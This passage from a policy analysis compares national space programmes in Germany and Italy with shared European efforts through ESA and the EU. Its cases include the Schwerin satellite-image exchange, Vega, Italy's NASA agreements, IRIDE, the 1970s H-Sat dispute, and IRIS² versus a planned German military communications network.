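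ESA's members pool money in a common budget for a satellite that they run together, and a member that leaves cannot take it. The Schwerin agreement was an exchange instead. Germany owned and controlled SAR-Lupe and France owned and controlled Helios 2, with no joint budget and no council to decide what to build next. If the agreement had collapsed, each country would have lost the other's images but kept its own satellites.

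Pooling and exchange also create different incentives. A country that has paid its share of a pooled satellite gets nothing more from its partners by building a similar one of its own. In an exchange, a country needs its own satellite to have images to offer. Germany received French images because it could supply radar images in return, so the agreement gave both governments a reason to maintain their national systems.

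Germany later paid about €210 million towards the French optical satellite CSO-3, which was closer to pooling, although France kept control of the satellite. In 2017 the German government also ordered optical satellites for its foreign intelligence service. In 2022 and 2023 Germany launched three radar satellites to succeed SAR-Lupe, and in 2024 the German press reported that two of them had failed to unfold their antennas.

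### €35 billion for military space

On 25 September 2025 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told an industry congress in Berlin that Germany would invest €35 billion in military space by 2030. The money will fund new early-warning, reconnaissance and communications satellites, including a planned military communications constellation. The OECD also lists protection against cyberattacks, backup systems and secure access to space. According to Korig in *Wettrennen im Weltall*, Pistorius justified the sum by pointing to Russian and Chinese activity in space. He said that Russian satellites were following two commercial satellites that the German armed forces use.

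The government published its first space security strategy on 19 November, a week before the Bremen meeting. The government wants Germany to be able to protect its satellites by itself and to have more influence on European security policy, according to Breaking Defense's *Europe’s time to shine in space?*. On the same day, the head of the German Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, said the plans included new radar satellites and perhaps optical and signals intelligence satellites. If Germany builds its own optical fleet, it will rely less on French images.

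Germany's €35 billion military space plan averages €7 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. The OECD puts Germany's entire civil space budget for 2025, including its payments to ESA, Eumetsat and the European Union's programme, at about €2.5 billion. The military plan is also more than twenty times the size of the national civil programme in 2024. France had budgeted about €6 billion for military space between 2024 and 2030, and in November 2025 Macron announced another €4.2 billion. France still operates more military satellites than Germany, and Germany's spending will take years to produce working systems. The €35 billion has only been announced, and parliament must still approve the money in each year's budget.

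Germany made its record pledge to ESA in the same season, so military spending did not visibly crowd out the shared programme. The defence ministry also contributed to ESA for the first time, giving about €292 million, less than 1% of the military package. DLR says this money will mainly support rocket development and work on space safety and security.

Germany put little into European Resilience from Space, a new ESA programme that is the agency's first step towards defence and will develop reconnaissance technology for civil and military use. According to the final ESA tables, Germany put €17 million into the programme's Earth observation part at Bremen, while Spain put in about €330 million, almost all of it for a Spanish group of satellites. Members had another year to decide on larger contributions, so Germany may still add to this. But when ESA first offered its members a programme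 with military uses, Germany kept nearly all its military space money under its own control. Asked about a proposed European Union space law, the government replied that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and it probably takes a similar view of spy satellites.

BDLI supports the military spending but worries that the armed forces, which want working systems soon, will buy what is already available, some of it from abroad, and that German firms may not develop the next generation. The defence ministry told the Bundestag that it spent about €15 million on space-related research and technology studies in 2025 and planned to spend €34 million in 2026. These figures lend the concern some support because they are small compared with the military programme's €7 billion a year, although the purchase contracts may also pay for some development.

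Germany has chosen to work with France on missile warning, one of the most sensitive fields. In October 2025 the two defence ministers signed a letter of intent for JEWEL, an early-warning system for missile attacks. Satellites would detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the ground would track the missile. European countries now depend on American satellites for the first warning. JEWEL is to build on earlier EU-funded studies, and other European countries may join.

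JEWEL is outside ESA and could become either an exchange or a pooled system. If Germany owns some of the satellites and France others, and they share the warnings, JEWEL will resemble the Schwerin agreement. If they buy the satellites together, neither country will be able to run the system alone. The letter of intent doesn't oblige either government to spend anything, so the choice remains open.

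### National rockets inside an ESA programme

Countries also compete inside ESA. The European Launcher Challenge is an optional programme that helps young companies develop rockets and then buys launches from them. Ten members committed €902 million to it at Bremen, about twice what ESA had proposed, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. Each government could choose which company's rocket to fund. The table shows these allocations in millions of euros and excludes €118 million, most of it British, that governments had not yet assigned to a rocket.

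| Rocket | Company and home country | Total assigned | From home country | Largest foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Isar Aerospace, Germany | 205.7 | 176.9 | Norway, 25.0 |
| RFA One | Rocket Factory Augsburg, Germany | 190.5 | 180.5 | United Kingdom, 10.0 |
| Maia | MaiaSpace, France | 184.2 | 179.0 | Germany, 4.2 |
| Miura | PLD Space, Spain | 169.1 | 169.0 | Germany, 0.1 |
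| Prime | Orbex, United Kingdom | 34.9 | 21.7 | Denmark, 8.0 |

About 93% of the money assigned to companies came from their own governments. France and Spain gave nothing to foreign rockets, and Germany gave them €6 million out of €363 million. Norway's contribution to Spectrum, the largest to a foreign rocket, also served a national interest, because Spectrum launches from a Norwegian spaceport. The programme is hardly a competition at this stage, since a German company can't win Spanish money by building a better rocket. That may change when ESA and other public customers start choosing whose launches to buy. ESA's Lucia Linares told SpaceNews that the decisions should lead to more competition and a wider choice of launch services (*How Spain and Poland pushed Europes new priorities with record contributions*).

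All this money counts as ESA spending in the statistics, although much of it pays for work that a national rocket programme would do. The government of Bavaria, where both German companies are based, was open about the attraction, announcing after the Bremen meeting that Germany's whole ESA contribution would be available for contracts in Germany.

The federal government's stated reason is that satellites are useless without an independent way to launch them. It expects demand for launches to rise sharply and wants new companies to start with small rockets, so that Europe can meet most of that demand itself. Bär added a political reason at Bremen. She wanted Germany, as the European Union's largest country, to lead in Europe and deal with NASA as an equal, according to SpaceNews' *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025* (2025). In April 2026 she told parliament that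 Germany wanted to win an international race in which China had caught up and India was taking part, as the Bundesregierung's *Aktuelle Stunde „Raumfahrtnation Deutschland“* (2026) records.

France's space minister, Philippe Baptiste, also spoke of strategic autonomy, but meant something different. France wants to keep rocket building centred on its own industry and to loosen the geographical return rule, which it blames for making European rockets less competitive. The German government supports the rule because it gives every member a reason to contribute. Yet France followed the same logic in the Launcher Challenge, putting its whole €179 million into a French rocket.

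Critics complain that this splits Europe's effort. Korig writes that Germany is struggling with a contradiction between the need to co-operate in Europe and the rivalry among its member states. ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, asked the ministers at Bremen, "Will you choose unity or fragmentation?" But he doesn't object to national spending as such. In Raumfahrt Concret's *Raumfahrt für Europa* (2026), he called Germany's €35 billion impressive and listed it among the signs that governments were doing more in space.

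The complaint is strongest for rockets. Five companies are developing small launchers for a market that may not support them all, and a government that has paid for a national rocket will find it hard to let the company fail. These rockets also would not have closed the gap of 2023 and 2024, because most are designed to lift about a tonne or less into low orbit, far less than Ariane 6. But a single shared project might not have attracted €902 million. Governments probably offered twice what ESA had proposed because they could send the money to their own companies.

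## Italy: national projects run through ESA and deals with NASA

Italy put nothing into the European Launcher Challenge. It already had a rocket inside ESA, Vega. Italian engineers designed Vega in the 1990s, and Italy has paid for most of it. Italy has often used ESA this way to carry out projects it wanted anyway. When ESA could not offer what Italy wanted, Italy made its own agreements, above all with NASA.

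### Vega becomes an ESA programme

In 1964 an American Scout rocket carried Italy's first satellite, San Marco, into orbit, and Italian crews later launched Scouts from a platform off the coast of Kenya. Italian firms learned to build solid-fuel motors, including boosters for Ariane. In the 1990s ASI and Italian industry drew on this experience to design a small rocket for satellites too light to need an Ariane. ESA took over the project in June 1998 and, in the words of ESA's *Vega programme*, "Europeanised" it. The aim was to lift 1.5 tonnes into a polar orbit 700 kilometres up.

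The partners first planned for Italy to pay 55% of Vega's cost and France 30%, with five smaller countries sharing the rest. France pulled out in 1999, arguing that Vega, which would cost about €370 million to develop, no longer suited the market for launching groups of small satellites. ESA then dropped the programme, as Moxon and Nativi reported in Flight International. Italy promised to build the rocket "come what may" and began looking for partners elsewhere. ASI also announced that it would stop supporting a research programme on future rockets, as well as improvements to Ariane 5, to which it had been due to give about €80 million. The other members would have had to cover the shortfall.

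The participating governments approved the money a year later, in December 2000, with Italy paying 65% and France 12.43%, according to SpaceNews. Belgium and the Netherlands together paid about 9%, and Spain, Sweden and Switzerland paid the remaining 13% or so. France probably came back partly because of Vega's first stage, a large solid-fuel motor called P80, whose technology could also be used in Ariane. CNES managed the motor's development on ESA's behalf.

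Italy could put pressure on France by threatening to withhold money from Ariane because ESA's rocket programmes are optional, so each member state chooses whether to fund them. The same freedom had let France leave Vega in the first place.

Annex IV was written for cases like Vega, in which Italy brought a national project to ESA and other members took real shares in it. Italy paid a slightly larger share of the cost of Vega than France had paid for Ariane, but it got less control. ESA headed the project team, which included staff from ASI and CNES. The rocket flew from French Guiana, and Arianespace, the French company that sells Ariane launches, sold Vega's too. Italy's position was strongest in manufacturing. ESA's *Vega organisation* names the main contractor as ELV, in which the Italian rocket maker Avio held 70% and ASI the other 30%. ASI was therefore funding the rocket, helping to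 manage it and earning a share of the contractor's profits.

### Avio takes over the launches

Vega first flew in 2012 and its more powerful successor, Vega C, in 2022. Vega C failed on its second flight, in December 2022, and did not fly again for two years. Europe therefore had neither of its current rockets flying for much of the gap between Ariane 5 and Ariane 6.

In November 2023, during that gap, ESA's members met in Seville and agreed to work towards letting Avio sell and operate Vega itself. This was part of a bargain that also included public support for Ariane 6, which France wanted, and competition among new small rockets, which Germany wanted. ESA reported that a Council resolution in 2024 allowed Avio to start selling launches immediately. In January 2025 Avio took over the contract to launch satellites for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. It signed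 the full operating arrangement with ESA that November, according to ESA's *Two arrangements mark a new step for Ariane 6 and Vega-C exploitation* (2025).

Avio ran its first launch in May 2026, which carried SMILE, an ESA satellite that studies the solar wind. In September it launched two more European satellites, Sentinel-3C and FLEX (Teleborsa, *Avio lancia con successo i satelliti Sentinel-3C e FLEX con Vega C*, 2026).

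Avio, an Italian company, now finds the customers for Vega C and receives the revenue, but Italy still could not operate the rocket alone. Avio launches it from a pad that ESA owns, at a base that CNES manages, and ESA monitors how Avio carries out the arrangement. Ariane 6 also uses Vega C's first-stage motor as a booster. This sharing helps keep down the costs of both rockets, so Italy and France would both lose if either programme ended.

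### Cargo modules for seats in orbit

Italy took part in the International Space Station both through ESA, as one of the main contributors to its part of the station, and through a separate agreement with NASA. In December 1991 ASI agreed to build cargo modules that the American space shuttle would carry to the station. Astronauts would unload the supplies, fill the module with waste and finished experiments, and send it home in the shuttle.

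NASA needed the modules. According to *Mini-Pressurized Logistics Module*, an enthusiast's history of the project, Boeing had wanted to build them but NASA could not afford to pay. ASI offered to finance the work, then priced at about $400 million, in return for time on the station. The two agencies revised the agreement in October 1997, after NASA had redesigned the station and Russia had joined.

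ASI says that under the final terms it supplied three modules, Leonardo, Raffaello and Donatello, each 6.6 metres long, and helped to operate them. In return it received 0.85% of NASA's share of the station's resources, which include research space, power and astronauts' working time. It also received six flights for Italian astronauts, three short ones on the shuttle and three long stays as station crew.

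ASI's research share came out of NASA's 76.6% and amounted to only about 0.65% of the research resources outside the Russian part of the station, compared with 8.3% for ESA. But ASI could give its whole share to Italian projects, while ESA divides its share among scientists from many countries. The flights were worth more, because the agreement with NASA reserved six places for Italians, whereas ESA has to share its places among several governments that all want to send their own citizens. Luca Parmitano and Samantha Cristoforetti, who both belong to ESA's astronaut corps, made their first flights in places that ASI had earned.

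NASA got less use out of the modules than it had planned. ASI had designed each one for 25 missions, but Leonardo and Raffaello flew only 12 times between them before the shuttle retired in 2011, and Donatello never flew. Italy still received its astronaut flights, the last in 2017. Leonardo stayed in orbit as a permanent storage room, so ASI describes Italy as the only European country with its own module on the station.

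In 1991 ESA's members were still arguing about what to build for the station, and did not settle on their main contribution, the Columbus laboratory, until 1995. Making this bargain directly with NASA let ASI avoid those arguments and give the main work to Alenia Spazio in Turin without having to find matching contracts for firms in other countries.

ESA also gained from the agreement. Alenia reused the cargo module's structure for Columbus, and in exchange ESA supplied life-support equipment for the three modules, according to *Multi-Purpose Logistics Module*, by the same enthusiast. Two of the station's connecting modules also used the design. The bilateral deal made the shared project cheaper, mainly because the same factory worked on both.

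### A habitat on the Moon

ASI is now seeking a similar bargain with NASA for the Moon. In June 2022 it agreed with NASA to do a preliminary design study for a pressurised module in which astronauts could live and work on the lunar surface. On 31 March 2026 Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister responsible for space, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, signed a statement of intent to co-operate on an American Moon base. NASA had announced a week earlier that it would build the base instead of the Gateway station. European Spaceflight's *Italy Signs Agreement with NASA to Cooperate on Moon Base* reports that the statement covers habitation modules, communications and science.

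The two governments have described the reward differently. Urso said that at least one Italian would fly on a future mission in Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Participates in 2nd U.S.-Italy Space Dialogue* was more cautious, describing Italian technology as "potentially leading to" an Italian on the surface. In September 2026 Isaacman went further than either, saying that Italy had committed $5 billion to the habitat and would get two places (Parsonson, 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*), but he gave no names or dates.

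That sum is larger than Italy's whole pledge to ESA at Bremen, though Italy would presumably spend it over many more years. The figure comes from the partner that would benefit from the money, and a statement of intent does not bind either government to pay for anything. NASA has disappointed Italy before. In 2001 the two countries' space agencies signed a framework for an Italian-built living module on the space station and discussed extra astronaut flights in return, according to SpaceNews. They still needed a binding agreement on who would do what, and the module was never built.

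Teodoro Valente, then ASI's president, said in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The impact on Italian companies* that the project would bring work to large and small firms and keep Italy in the lead in building space habitats. He compared it to the 1997 agreement, which he said had enabled Italian industry to build about half of the station's living modules. The Turin factory, which now belongs to Thales Alenia Space, had also been building modules for Gateway, so it needed new work.

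Italy's other motive is to avoid the queue for seats. ESA gets seats on flights to the Moon in return for what it builds for NASA, and its members then have to agree on who goes first. At Bremen, Aschbacher promised the first seat to a German. TecnoAndroid's *Artemis, due astronauti italiani cammineranno sulla Luna* points out that Italy's agreement with NASA avoids this process and expects some resentment inside ESA. The Italian government says that its seats would come on top of any it gets through ESA. Italy pledged almost as much as Germany to ESA's exploration programme at Bremen, so it has not obviously cut its support for the shared programme. But it made that pledge four months before it signed the statement with NASA, so its next pledge will be a better test.

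### COSMO-SkyMed and the exchange with France

Italy kept COSMO-SkyMed, an important group of radar satellites, entirely outside ESA. ASI and the defence ministry paid for it together. The first four satellites went into orbit between June 2007 and November 2010, and a second generation began to replace them in 2019. Military and civilian users share the satellites but order images through separate channels, and defence has priority in a crisis. Civilian uses include monitoring the Santorini volcano with Greek scientists.

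Sharing the satellites let the two ministries split a cost that neither wanted to bear alone. It also made the project half military, so it was a poor fit for ESA and it was unclear whether Annex IV applied.

In January 2001, before it had built any of its COSMO-SkyMed satellites, Italy signed an agreement with France in Turin. Italy would supply radar images from COSMO-SkyMed, and France would supply optical images from two new satellites called Pléiades. France made a similar agreement with Germany at Schwerin eighteen months later. Italy had to wait for the optical images, because the first Pléiades satellite was not launched until December 2011, more than four years after the first COSMO-SkyMed.

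These two agreements suited France but were less efficient for Europe as a whole. Germany and Italy each needed radar images to offer, so each built a radar system. Between 2006 and 2010, the two countries launched eleven radar satellites in the same frequency band, including Germany's civil satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. The first COSMO-SkyMed satellite and TerraSAR-X were launched a week apart. The second system made more frequent images possible, but a jointly planned system could probably have done the same work with fewer satellites.

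ASI later partnered with Argentina, whose SAOCOM satellites use radar with a longer wavelength than ASI's. The longer wavelength penetrates vegetation better, and the two countries operate their systems together. ASI has agreements with more than a dozen countries outside ESA, including Argentina, Japan, India, China and Kenya.

### IRIDE, a national system that ESA buys

ASI owns the satellites of IRIDE, Italy's newest Earth observation system, but ESA manages the system's development and signs the contracts with industry. Once each part of the system works, ESA hands it to ASI to operate. Most of the money comes from Italy's share of the European Union's Covid-19 recovery fund, and the Italian government has added some of its own.

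The programme has a budget of €1.1 billion and should eventually have 68 satellites in six groups, according to *Italy launches online Earth observation service IRIDE*, a notice from a Ukrainian government space centre. 9colonne's *space italy expands iride constellation with 7 new satellites* also gives a cost of over a billion. The launch dates below come from ASI's *Satellite Constellation for Earth Observation* and later announcements by ASI and ESA.

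| Launch date | Satellites | Total in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | 1 HEO | 1 |
| 23 June 2025 | 7 HEO | 8 |
| 28 November 2025 | 8 Eaglet II | 16 |
| 30 March 2026 | 8 Eaglet II | 24 |
| 3 May 2026 | 7 HEO | 31 |
| 1 October 2026 | 8 Eaglet II | 39 |

The HEO satellites, built by the Turin company Argotec, weigh about 60 kilograms and take detailed colour images. ASI's *IRIDE* (2026) reports that 25 are planned and that fourteen of the fifteen in orbit had entered service by 1 December 2026. The Eaglet II satellites, from OHB Italia, weigh 25 kilograms and also pick up ships' identification signals. That group is now complete, according to ASI's *IRIDE completa il dispiegamento della costellazione Eaglet II* (2026).

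At least five of the six launches used SpaceX's Falcon 9, so the Italian-led Vega C rocket has not yet made much difference to IRIDE. *I primi sei satelliti radar di IRIDE, costruiti da Thales Alenia Space* (Maglione, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, technicians in French Guiana were preparing the first six radar satellites for a Vega C launch.

Italy probably chose to use ESA partly for speed. The recovery fund came with deadlines, and Italy wanted several companies to build different kinds of satellite at the same time. ESA already had staff who knew how to write contracts for this kind of work and test what the companies built. IRIDE met the recovery plan's target for satellites in orbit seven months early. ASI expects to finish the system by the end of 2028 and will then have to find money to replace satellites as they wear out.

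### What "national" means when ESA signs the contract

Other governments now use ESA in the same way. Greece has a small-satellite programme, and Spain, Portugal and Poland have national projects under way. Contracts with individual governments provide about €650 million, or 7.9%, of ESA's €8.26 billion budget for 2026, according to Altagrove's *ESA 2026 budget up 7.6% with early effect of ministerial conference* (2026). Much of this money also comes from the recovery fund, so the share may fall as the fund runs out.

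Unlike an optional programme, even one that a single country dominates, a contract of this kind involves no other member. For IRIDE, Italy alone decided what to buy, and the work could go to factories in Italy. ESA acts as a hired project manager and places the contracts, but its *Italy’s Earth monitoring programme reaches new milestone* (2026) calls IRIDE "a national mission".

IRIDE is less clearly national in its funding and the ownership of its contractors. Most of the money came from the European Union. OHB Italia belongs to a German group, and the French company Thales owns two-thirds of Thales Alenia Space. IRIDE is national mainly because the Italian government controls it. The government chose the satellites, and it doesn't have to ask ESA's Council before deciding who receives the images or whether to replace the system.

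IRIDE mostly supplements the shared programmes. Copernicus already provides free images of all of Europe, but Italian authorities wanted sharper and more frequent ones of their own coasts, rivers and cities. IRIDE would also be a hedge against a quarrel with ESA, because ASI could keep operating the satellites. Building the next generation without ESA would be harder. Italy has the factories, and ASI managed COSMO-SkyMed itself, but ASI's engineers get less practice at running projects each time it hands one to ESA.

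Annex IV calls for governments to open their national projects to other members, but under these contracts a government brings its project to ESA and keeps it as its own. ESA still gains some influence, since it can press for common technical standards and notice when two countries are about to buy the same thing. But it has little reason to refuse a paying government because a neighbouring country already has a similar satellite.

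These contracts also make it harder to separate ASI's ESA spending from its national spending than it is for Germany. Italy's pledge at Bremen comes to roughly €1.15 billion a year if it pays evenly over three years. IRIDE would average a little over €150 million a year if its budget covered 2022 to 2028. IRIDE's budget counts as ESA spending based on who signs the contracts, but as national spending based on who owns the satellites. The Moon habitat would shift the balance much further. If the sum Isaacman announced were spread over ten years, Italy would pay almost three times as much each year for the habitat as for IRIDE. Italy is also considering its own satellites for secure communications.

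## Communications satellites built beside a shared project

Germany's armed forces are preparing to order their own communications satellites while the European Union builds a shared network, IRIS², for its governments. ESA's members split in a similar way over television satellites in the late 1970s. The satellites from that dispute stopped working long ago, so we can see what each side gained and lost.

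### Why France and Germany left H-Sat

In 1976 ESA's staff proposed a large communications satellite, soon called H-Sat, that could broadcast television directly to household dishes. Earlier satellites were too weak for this and sent their signals to big ground stations. H-Sat would use Ariane's lifting power, and ESA hoped it would prepare European firms for a new market. In 1977 an international conference gave each European country its own channels for these broadcasts, so governments could expect to run national services and had less reason to want a shared one.

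*The Third Phase of the Telecommunications Programme* (Russo, 1998) describes a disagreement about the first satellite's purpose. France, Germany and the Scandinavian countries wanted a regular television service soon, while other members mainly wanted to experiment. In October 1978 ESA's staff suggested a compromise in which members would jointly develop one satellite platform that each country could later fit with its own broadcasting equipment. The first satellite, H-Sat, would fly in 1982, with an orbital position and a channel chosen to suit Germany. A satellite for regular service would follow in 1984, and national systems after that.

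ESA's plan already allowed national satellites. France and Germany objected to sharing the development of the platform, and in late 1978 they told the other members that they would build a satellite nationally or as a pair. France's decision was a surprise because it had supported H-Sat until then.

The strongest motive was probably control over who did the work. The German firm MBB and the French firm Aérospatiale had already built the Symphonie satellite together and won a large part of the work on Intelsat V, a satellite for the global telephone system. The two governments wanted to combine these firms' skills without having to spread contracts across ESA's members.

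France and Germany also hoped for exports. Muller (1987), in *International Collaboration in Advanced Technology*, an Oxford thesis based partly on unpublished ESA documents, reports that the prospect of large sales to China was once a strong argument for leaving. Timing mattered too, because the two countries wanted a working service rather than an experiment. But leaving did not get them one sooner, since ESA had offered a launch in 1982 and the first Franco-German satellite flew in November 1987.

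The split damaged H-Sat before either country had formally left. MBB and Aérospatiale were also the core of Eurosatellite, the group ESA had asked to study H-Sat. When ESA requested a detailed price, the group sent figures that ESA's staff considered artificial. The staff partly blamed firms for letting parallel national projects influence them.

In December 1978, some delegations reminded France and Germany that the Convention's duty to Europeanise national activities also covered applications satellites. The two countries still refused to approve even a small further study. In January 1979 the Director General asked members to decide whether they wanted collective action, and warned that any other course would violate "both the spirit and the letter" of the Convention. The Swiss delegation reminded France that its partners were supporting Ariane and the base in French Guiana. France and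 Germany replied that their national studies were unfinished. In April 1980 they signed a treaty to build two television satellites, TV-SAT for Germany and TDF for France.

### Olympus and the Franco-German satellites

Britain considered building a large communications satellite alone but decided it would cost too much. In May 1979 it asked ESA for a new proposal, which became L-Sat, later called Olympus. The design had a large platform and several experimental payloads, including one for television and one for business communications. Members approved its development in December 1981, with Britain paying about 34% and Italy 33%. The Netherlands, Canada, Belgium, Spain, Denmark and Austria paid most of the rest.

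After France and Germany left, ESA had to avoid designs that needed technology only French or German firms could supply, according to Muller. Even so, almost 19% of the work went to companies outside the participating countries, mostly American ones. French and German firms received about 5.5% of it, although their governments paid nothing towards the programme.

The approved budget for Olympus was 388.5 million accounting units (ESA's currency unit at the time), or about $520 million at the rate implied by another ESA contract from 1980. Early estimates for the Franco-German programme were about $180 million, with Germany paying 54% and France 46%. The sums are not directly comparable, because the Olympus budget included a launch and a wider range of experiments. But Eurosatellite had to meet a fixed price and the wishes of only two governments, so leaving the shared project plausibly made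 the Franco-German satellites cheaper to develop.

Four of the five satellites had serious failures. One of TV-SAT 1's solar panels failed to open after launch and blocked an antenna, so the satellite never went into service. Its replacement, launched in August 1989, worked. Both French satellites, launched in 1988 and 1990, had amplifier failures. Olympus went into orbit in July 1989. Controllers lost it for more than two months in 1991, and in August 1993 another failure used up most of its remaining fuel and ended the mission.

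By then SES, a private company from Luxembourg, had taken much of the market. Its first Astra satellite, built in the United States and launched in December 1988, carried 16 television channels, while TV-SAT could carry five. Astra's signal was weaker, but receivers had improved so much that a small dish could pick it up. European governments had spent a decade developing powerful satellites that viewers no longer needed. Russo thinks hardly anyone in the late 1970s could have foreseen Astra's success.

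The Franco-German partners did better than ESA in exports. Muller reports that Sweden, Norway and Finland chose a version of the Franco-German design for the Tele-X satellite, and that another version won the contract for Arabsat, which served 21 Arab countries. One of the losing bids for Arabsat was based on ESA's Olympus and ECS designs. The sales to China had not happened when Muller wrote, and Olympus had found no customer outside the countries that paid for it. Only one Olympus ever flew, although ESA had once thought that European firms might sell 20 to 30 large platforms. Aérospatiale later developed its work with MBB into the Spacebus satellite family, which its successor, Thales Alenia Space, still sells.

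### Did leaving harm ESA, and could a rule have prevented it?

France and Germany's departure took money, experienced firms and time from the shared project. It also left two groups of European companies competing with each other for Arabsat. The two countries also left ESA's technology programme for communications satellites, and the remaining members turned that programme into support for Olympus.

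But the departure probably did not cause Olympus's commercial failure. A jointly funded H-Sat would also have been a powerful television satellite, and Astra would have undercut it too. The members who stayed also benefited. British Aerospace led the work of building Olympus, a role it would have been less likely to win against MBB and Aérospatiale, and the participants could test the services that interested them.

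Humphreys, in *Satellite Broadcasting Policy In West Germany*, calls the withdrawal the end of a common European satellite policy. That is true of television satellites but too strong for communications satellites as a whole, because ESA continued to develop the ECS telephone satellites, which it handed over to Eutelsat from 1983.

The ESA Convention could not have stopped France and Germany from building TV-SAT and TDF. It came into force six months after they signed their treaty. Had it already been in force, they could still have declined to join an optional programme. Annex IV would have required them to offer the other members a part in the two projects, but they could have gone ahead without agreement.

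A stricter rule might have banned members from developing a satellite of the same kind as a shared one. It could have stopped TV-SAT, but it could not have made France and Germany pay for H-Sat. It would also have needed to ban purchases, because otherwise the two countries' telephone authorities could have ordered television satellites from Eurosatellite. France and Germany had the most to lose from such a rule, so they would have had little reason to accept it.

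The other members had some leverage, as the Swiss delegation hinted, because France needed their money for Ariane and they could withhold it. Italy later used a similar threat to get Vega approved. But Switzerland and the others also wanted a European rocket, so withholding the money would have hurt them too.

### What IRIS² is

IRIS² will give European governments, armed forces and emergency services encrypted communications that do not depend on foreign networks such as SpaceX's Starlink. It belongs to the European Union, and ESA oversees its development and testing. In August 2026 the European Commission signed an agreement with SpaceRISE, a consortium of the satellite operators SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat, to begin building it. According to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances*, the network will have 348 satellites, 330 of them in low orbit and 18 higher up,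 with the first launches by 2029.

The August agreement added 66 satellites for government use only. They will increase secure government capacity by 60% within the EU and should be among the first to launch. Forrester (2026), in *Europe increases IRIS2 project size*, puts the budget at €15.6 billion, up from between €10.5 billion and €11 billion in December 2024. He also reports that the expansion will need a still unannounced amount of extra money, so €15.6 billion may not be the final figure.

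The Commission acts as the anchor customer, committing to buy services, while SpaceRISE develops the network and runs it under a 12-year concession, as Industriemagazin's *IRIS² gegen die Starlink-Abhängigkeit* explains. The operators also invest their own money and expect to earn it back by selling spare capacity. SES has cut its planned contribution from €1.8 billion to at most €1.35 billion and expects a return of at least 10%. Eutelsat plans to invest about €3.4 billion, including equipment for its commercial services.

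Some governments are adding national money. *EU moves IRIS2 satellite project into full-scale deployment* (Pala, 2026) lists €656 million from Poland, €500 million from Hungary and a planned €1.6 billion to €2 billion from Spain. Other contributions were still under discussion in August. The EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 is also supposed to help pay for the expansion.

### Germany's and Italy's plans

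Rheinmetall, OHB and Airbus are to build Germany's planned network, SATCOMBw 4, as part of the €35 billion military space package. At the end of November 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the armed forces would sign the contract within weeks. Infodifesa's *La Germania prepara uno “Starlink militare” da 15 miliardi* adds that parliament's budget committee should consider it in early 2027. The table compares the plan with IRIS².

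| | IRIS² | SATCOMBw 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | European Commission | German armed forces |
| Satellites | 348 | 600 in the latest report, 100 to more than 200 in others |
| Reported cost | €15.6 billion, before any extra money for the expansion | about €15 billion, including tax and ten years' operation |
| First launches | by 2029 | 2030 at the earliest |
| Main users | EU governments, plus the operators' commercial customers | German armed forces |

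The German figures are still uncertain. In March, Mediasat's *Mini-Starlink* (2026) cited a Der Spiegel report of at least 100 satellites for €8 billion to €10 billion, excluding tax and operating costs. Adding 19% tax makes that €9.5 billion to €11.9 billion, which would leave roughly €3 billion to €5.5 billion of the later figure for ten years of operation. The price of the network itself may therefore have risen little, although it would be surprising if 600 satellites cost about the same as 100.

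Mediasat's *Німеччина розгорне на орбіті угруповання з понад тисячі супутників* (2026) relayed another Handelsblatt report in July, which gave a total of up to 1,200 German military satellites, about 1,000 of them for reconnaissance. That would leave room for only about 200 communications satellites, so the 600 reported in November implies either a larger total or a different mix.

The new satellites would join two large ones that Germany ordered from Airbus in 2024 for €2.1 billion. According to Airforce Technology's *Airbus lands €2.1bn deal for Bundeswehr military satellites*, that system should serve the armed forces well into the 2040s. Its satellites will stay about 36,000 kilometres above a fixed point on the equator. Signals to and from satellites at 1,000 kilometres take much less time, which helps soldiers control drones and exchange data on the move.

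Italy is at an earlier stage. In early 2025, while considering a contract with Starlink for official communications, the government asked ASI to study a national network in low orbit. In May 2026 the government approved a ten-year space strategy that treats space as critical to national sovereignty. Key4biz's *Spazio, strategia italiana. Spagnulo* quotes Marcello Spagnulo, an adviser to the ministerial committee that approved the strategy, as saying the strategy now needs a plan of action. Italy would have to fund a network alongside its pledges to ESA and its possible habitat on the Moon.

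### The case for a separate German network, and against it

Control is Germany's strongest argument for having its own network. Fanpage.it's *La Germania vuole il suo Starlink militare* reports that Germany wants a network that its armed forces control and that does not depend on foreign companies. IRIS² would free Germany from American providers, but Germany would still share it with other governments and with operators from Luxembourg, France and Spain. In a crisis, several armies might want the same capacity at once, and the German defence ministry could not decide alone who gets it.

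The armed forces also have needs that a network for many governments may not meet. They want the new satellites to resist jamming, work with their existing equipment, and link vehicles, ships, aircraft and drones. IRIS² could meet some of these needs, especially with the 66 government satellites added, but its designers have to serve police forces and disaster agencies too.

Speed is a weaker argument for a national network. Germany once hoped to launch up to 40 satellites by 2029, but it now expects to start in 2030 at the earliest, a year after IRIS². Until then it plans to use Lightspeed, a network that the Canadian company Telesat is building. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bericht* (2026) describes this as a temporary solution. Lightspeed will launch on SpaceX rockets and should offer global service in early 2028, according to Forrester's *Canada's DIA makes Telesat Lightspeed order* (2026).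 Germany could have rented the same capacity while it waited for IRIS². It does have grounds to doubt the IRIS² timetable, since the EU originally wanted full service by 2027.

Industrial interest probably plays a part, as it did in 1979. German firms will supply parts of IRIS², but none of its three operators is German, and the Belgian firm Aerospacelab is due to supply more than three-quarters of the satellites. In the national project, German companies would build the network and could also run it. Muller concluded in 1987 that large, advanced European countries should collaborate when they wanted secure supplies and act nationally when they wanted economic growth. The German government says it is acting nationally for security, but the project would also suit the aim of economic growth.

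The main objection is that Germany and the EU would each pay for their own satellites, control centres and encryption, and then for replacing the satellites as they wore out. Handelsblatt estimates the cost of maintaining Germany's military satellites, including those for reconnaissance, at €1 billion a year. Members of the governing coalition also worry that the price may be too high without competition, because the armed forces asked Rheinmetall, OHB and Airbus for separate proposals but the three companies submitted a joint one.

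Supporters can fairly reply that armies need a second network in case an enemy disables the first. But Airbus and OHB are working on both systems, and if the two networks used the same parts or software, a single flaw could affect both.

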